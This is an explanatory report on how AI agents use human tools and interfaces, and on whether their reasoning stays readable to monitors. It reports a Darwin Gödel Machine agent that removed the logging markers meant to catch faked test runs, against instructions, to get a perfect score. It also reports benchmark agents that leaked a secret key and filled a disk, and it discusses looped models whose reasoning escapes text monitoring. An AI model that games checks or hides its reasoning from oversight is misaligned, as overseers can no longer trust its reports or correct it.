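*Deal or No Deal?* by Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues describes agents that bargained over books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each agent. The agents first learned from human negotiations and then practised through reinforcement learning, which rewarded good deals but not good English. When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, and the published samples repeat phrases such as "to me" many times. Many news reports in 2017 exaggerated this work, saying that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language.

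The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they trained one agent against a fixed one that imitated human negotiators. The drift shows that training can make text less readable when the reward doesn't depend on readability, but it isn't evidence that the agents had found a better language.

The second story is about GibberLink, which Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a hackathon in February 2025. In their video, two voice agents arranging a hotel booking by phone discover that they are both AI systems and switch from English to beeps. The developers had told the agents to switch, and the beeps came from ggwave, an existing library by Georgi Gerganov that encodes text as sound. Many viewers nevertheless thought the agents had made up a language.

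The beeps in the demonstration carried ordinary text that anyone with the ggwave library could decode, although *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites it as a case of agents abandoning human language for greater bandwidth. Ggwave sends roughly 8 to 16 characters of English a second, about as many as a person speaks. The benefit was that neither agent had to generate or recognise speech.

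### Reasoning that doesn't appear in words

Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability is closely correlated with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Russian magazine Инк cites earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

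Some developers also build models that do more computation before producing each token. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. In published work, the largest models that feed vectors back internally are looped transformers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes SMELT, a September 2026 study with models of up to 54 billion parameters. SMELT estimates that looping cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by about 7% to 18%.

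In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, writes that part of a looping model's reasoning never appears in language, and that several safety experts mainly feared other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka explains that a looping model can still write out its reasoning, with extra computation before each token, whereas Kahn describes the final answer as its only output in natural language. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but doubts that this explains why its written reasoning has become shorter.

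Astra still works through human interfaces, whatever happens inside it before each token. When Raschka asked it to redraw a picture of him, it used the mouse in a browser version of Microsoft Paint.

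## What deployed agents use and what tools they build

Most agents in products work through existing software, as Astra did when it used the mouse in Paint. As of late 2026, developers connect agents to such software in four main ways. The agent can operate a screen, run shell commands, call tools through a shared protocol, or write a program that calls those tools. Many systems combine these methods. For example, the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can click and type on a desktop and run shell commands on the same machine.

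### Claiming expenses on a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. In one of them, the agent has to submit a travel claim through an old expenses website:

1. It reads the company's guide, which is already open, for the account codes and upload rules.
2. It finds the receipts and tickets in an email account and matches them with charges on a bank's website.
3. It looks up missing employee details in an earlier claim.
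4. It fills in the form, and changes its plan if a new email alters the facts.
5. It asks the user about any evidence that doesn't fit.
6. It checks the claim and submits it.

In the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, the agent works from screenshots throughout. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks at an average cost of about $72 per attempt. On the later leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 finished 44.3% at its highest effort setting and between 33% and 37% at lower ones.

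Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that an agent finishes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task. The partial score also gives credit for incomplete work. Opus 5 had a partial score of 77.7%, so it earned about 60% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. Incomplete work is of little use, however, to someone who needed a claim submitted if the agent never submitted it.

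OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. The score covers only the subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 77.7%. Two people completed each task while checking the benchmark, which shows the tasks are possible but doesn't give a human success rate.

Tasks in the original OSWorld take a person about two minutes each. According to Epoch AI, people completed 72% of them. Agents now score well above that. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows that Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% in August 2026 using only the screen. An agent that could also run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, reached 90.2%.

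The 72% probably understates what an experienced user could do. The people tested were students who probably hadn't used some of the programs before, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected many of the tasks. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so 90% may be close to the maximum score.

Agents can also do damage while producing a correct result. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a software project with a secret key still in it. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. OpenAI reports that on its own test of risky computer tasks, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, down from 22.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

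### What agents do when they have a choice

Agents often avoid the graphical interface even in benchmarks designed to test how well they use it. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can do it with a short Python script. Some models downloaded Python packages even though they had no separate tool for running code. In Epoch AI's example, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two libraries for working with spreadsheets and tables.

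Models differ a lot in how they divide their work between code and the screen. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well when the data had a clear structure, but it was more likely to miss requirements that appeared only on the visible page. MiniMax M3 switched between the two styles the most and scored zero on 45% of the tasks, though it was also a weaker model.

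All these models had the same tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain the split. Differences in training and in how each model sent its actions probably explain much of it. Claude used Anthropic's own screen tool, while the others wrote Python that moved the mouse and pressed keys. The researchers analysed only one run per model and treat these patterns as descriptive.

Benchmarks increasingly let agents use both graphical programs and a terminal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it in September. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported a score 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost.

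### Answering a question from the shell

Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers employees' questions about company data. Suppose someone asks in Slack how many customers upgraded last month. The agent has a folder of text files that describe the company's data, including what each measure means and how the tables connect. It might start with commands like these:

```
grep -r "upgrade" catalog/
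cat catalog/subscriptions.yml
```

The first finds files that mention upgrades, and the second prints one of them. The agent then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it and posts the answer.

An earlier version of Vercel's agent d0 had 17 specialized tools for jobs such as searching the catalogue, planning a query and checking its syntax. *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes how Vercel kept only the tool that runs SQL and added one that runs shell commands. The average time per question fell from 275 seconds to 77, and the agent answered all five test questions instead of four.

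Five questions are far too few to show that the new agent is more accurate. Vercel also reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps but took 100 on one question, so the average can't cover all five. Vercel has a commercial interest, because it sells the isolated environment in which d0 runs its commands. Still, the result agrees with the larger comparisons of coding agents, in which strong models needed little more than a shell.

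Vercel adds that the change worked only because its data files were already clear and consistently named. People had done much of the work of making the data usable for an agent by documenting it rather than by writing special commands.

### Calling tools through the Model Context Protocol

Many business services have no useful command line. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to them. Each agent needs client software and each service needs server software, so developers don't have to build a separate connector for every agent-service pair.

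Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* uses the example of a user who wants a meeting transcript from Google Drive attached to a sales record in Salesforce, a customer database. With ordinary MCP calls, the request goes like this:

1. The user authorises access to both services. In Anthropic's hosted product, the platform stores this permission and supplies it for each connection, as Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes.
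2. The client asks each server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and inputs.
3. The client adds these descriptions to the text that the model reads.
4. The model writes a call to fetch the document. The Drive server returns the transcript, and the client adds it to the model's text.
5. The model writes a second call, to update the sales record, and copies the whole transcript into it.
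6. The Salesforce server saves the change and confirms it.

A person can read all these messages, so MCP is an agent-oriented interface. But in the example, the transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and the model may make a mistake while copying it. An agent with thousands of tools may also have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens of descriptions before it reads the request.

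Anthropic, which created MCP, calls it the industry's de facto standard and says that developers have built thousands of servers. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but other companies do use MCP. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can connect to MCP servers, and *LongHorizon-Harness* sends its mouse clicks through one. The spread of MCP, which people can read, is roughly what we would expect from Hanson's argument about shared standards.

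Agents don't always use the tools they have, though. OSWorld-MCP (2025) gave agents both the screen and MCP tools, and the agent framework Agent-S2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each had a tool invocation rate of only 30%. Newer models may do better. Some developers also avoid MCP. Willison wrote in *Code execution with MCP* (2025) that he had stopped using it with coding agents because he found command-line programs and libraries more effective.

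### Writing a program that calls the tools

An agent can handle the same request by writing code, an approach that researchers had tested as CodeAct in 2024. Each MCP tool appears as a function in a file. The agent looks through the folders, reads the two files it needs and writes a program roughly like this:

```
const doc = await drive.getDocument({ id: "abc123" });
await salesforce.updateRecord({
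    id: "lead-42",
    data: { notes: doc.content }
});
```

The transcript goes straight from one service to the other without the model having to read or copy it. Using a worked example, Anthropic estimates that this reduces total token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but the post doesn't describe a test.

*Code execution with MCP*, by the analyst firm AIMultiple, compares agents that call tools directly with agents that call them through code. It reports that agents used 775,000 tokens in total with direct calls and 175,000 with code, a reduction of 77.4%. The agent loaded about 15,400 tokens of tool descriptions each time with direct calls and about 3,300 with code. Both totals imply about 50 calls, so the descriptions made up nearly all the input. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from leaving out unneeded descriptions, which a developer can also do without having the agent write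 code.

Repeated descriptions also cost less than the number of tokens suggests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, OpenAI charges $8 per million new input tokens but $0.40 per million for tokens that its service has recently processed and stored. The repeated descriptions still take up room in the model's input.

A company needs a secure place to run an agent's code, with limits on what the code can reach and how much computing it can use. A reviewer can easily follow the short program, but the agent's log may no longer contain the transcript that moved between the services. This can help with privacy, because the software can keep customers' phone numbers away from the model, but someone investigating a mistake later may have to look for the data elsewhere.

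### Companies that changed their agents' tools

| Company | Change | Result it reports |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Cut Copilot's default tools from 40 to 13 | 2 to 5 points more success, responses 0.4 seconds faster |
| Vercel | Cut d0's tools from 17 to 2 | 275 seconds per question down to 77 |
| Vercel | Replaced most special tools in a sales-call summariser with files and a shell | About $1.00 per call down to $0.25 |
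| Anthropic | Let agents load tool descriptions only when needed and call tools from code | 150,000 tokens down to 2,000 in its example |

All these companies sell products related to the changes, and companies are more likely to write about a change that worked. GitHub's result has the best support, since it draws on standard coding benchmarks, two models and a live comparison with users. But GitHub also added software that picks which tools to show for each request, so the shorter list may not account for the whole gain.

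Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, which describes the sales-call agent, attributes the result to models' extensive training on code. If that is right, these companies removed tools because their models already had a lot of practice with one designed for people.

### What websites offer to agents

Websites can also provide something other than a screen. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed a file called llms.txt in 2024. It gives a short description of the site and links to plain-text versions of its important pages:

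```
# Oak Desk Shop
> Desks and chairs, with delivery in the UK.

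## Help
- [Returns](/returns.md): how to send an item back
```

An llms.txt file saves a model from searching through menus, advertisements and layout code, but only if an agent looks for it. In 2025, John Mueller of Google said that no AI service he knew of had announced using llms.txt, and that site owners could see from their server logs that these services didn't request it. The file is more promising for coding agents, because a developer can point one directly to the llms.txt file for a software library's documentation.

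WebMCP, which engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed in 2025, is meant to let agents act on web pages as well as read them. A web page registers some of its functions as tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. A furniture shop could register `add_to_basket`, and an agent in the user's browser could call it with a product number instead of looking for the button. The user would still see the basket change on the page.

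Google made an early version of WebMCP available for testing in Chrome in 2026, which shows interest among browser makers but not that agents use it much. Ordinary web pages already work for both shops and agent developers, so shops have little reason to write WebMCP tools until many agents call them, and developers have little reason to rely on tools that few shops offer.

### Agents that change their own tools

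In all the cases so far, people decided which tools the agent would have. Zhang, Hu and colleagues went further in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code while the language model inside it stays the same. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent studies a record of a task it failed and proposes an improvement to its own code.
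3. The modified agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it isn't the best version so far.

The first agent had a shell and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

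Live-SWE-agent, from Xia, Wang and colleagues later that year, makes tools while it works on a task. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, with only a shell, and its instructions encourage it to write scripts that would help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 75.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent. Newer models come close to the maximum score with just the shell, so there is now much less to gain.

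GPT-6 Astra made a notation instead of a program to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote each game's rules as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

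| System | What it made | Similar human tool |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A viewer for selected lines of a file | The viewer in a code editor |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A command that replaces one piece of text | Find and replace |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A step that compares several possible fixes | Code review |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A record of earlier attempts and why they failed | A lab notebook |
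| Live-SWE-agent | An editor that confirms each change | SWE-agent's edit command |
| Live-SWE-agent | A reader for MARC, a format for library catalogues | Software that librarians use |
| GPT-6 Astra | A shorthand for rules and positions | Chess notation |

None of these is an opaque representation. The first two systems produced ordinary code, although they were scored only on solved tasks. Several of their tools closely resemble the commands people designed for SWE-agent in 2024, perhaps because both systems faced the same problem of editing long files reliably. The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of such tools, so the resemblance is weak evidence of independent discovery.

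Astra's shorthand is the closest of the three to a new language. Nobody designed it, and it apparently helped with games Astra had not seen before. A person could still study it, because it consists of written symbols and rules. ARC Prize's scores measure how efficiently Astra played, not how long a person would take to learn the notation.

A readable tool can still mislead the people who rely on it. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted to stop agents from pretending that they had run tests, so they added markers to the log that let software detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to. The change was in ordinary source code, so the researchers could find it, but only by inspecting the code.

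Agents also need somewhere to keep what they have learned. Bolin described how Codex has used an encrypted item to carry a long conversation forward. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in which the agent keeps notes and can search its earlier messages and tool results, because repeated compression lost details such as why an earlier fix had failed. A method closer to human note-taking may have replaced a less readable one simply because it worked better.

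### Designing proteins with general tools

Protein design is a useful case outside software because researchers had already adopted specialised AI models whose internal calculations people can't read. A protein is a chain of chemical building blocks, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. To design one that attaches to a given target, researchers need a suitable shape and then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. One of the models they use, RFdiffusion, is a neural network that generates shapes.

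In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, general-purpose language models do this work by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI and its research partner Onava tested small proteins designed to attach to five targets:

1. GPT-6.2 received the structure of a target and the place where the new protein should attach.
2. It wrote code that generated possible shapes.
3. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, proposed amino acid sequences for them.
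4. Other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.
5. Onava made 322 of the proteins and tested whether they attached.

Thirty-five of the designed proteins, or 10.9%, bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Successes ranged from 18 for one target to one for another. RFdiffusion's original study reported higher success rates, but the rates are hard to compare because they depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs first and what they count as binding.

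In other experiments, the general models also wrote the sequences. GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

The general models are much worse than the specialised model ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's complete shape from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the internal model averaged 0.38 and ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. ESMFold2 was also one of the models used to choose candidates, so the laboratory results don't show that a general model can do the whole job alone.

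UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the language models partly reproduce designs from their training data. There is some evidence against this. For one new shape, OpenAI's model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. In a test by Xinming Tu of the company Phylo, recent Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised models did.

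A general model wrote code to do part of the work that opaque specialised networks had done. OpenAI says the main advantage is flexibility. A researcher can ask for a protein with a certain number of coils by changing the prompt, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training to accept a new kind of request. Biologists can read the model's code, although they may not be able to tell from it why one shape attaches and another doesn't.

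### Why use doesn't reveal preference

An agent may use a tool because it works best, because nothing else is available, or because the agent has practised with it. The expenses website in *OSWorld 2.0* was built for people, and the agent has to use it whether or not it suits the agent. Benchmark designers also influence which tools agents use. Only 34% of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* list graphical software as the main tool, while *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately focuses on working through the screen.

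Monitoring also affects what companies deploy. OpenAI monitors Astra with software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. This software would have less to check if agents exchanged vectors instead of text. Companies may be trying such exchanges internally without publishing the results.

Changing a single factor would be more informative. Suppose the expenses website adds MCP tools that cover everything on its pages. Researchers could run the same agents before and after the change, without any new training. If the agents switched to the tools at once and finished more claims, the screen had been limiting them. If they switched only after practising with the tools, they had used the screen largely because of their training.
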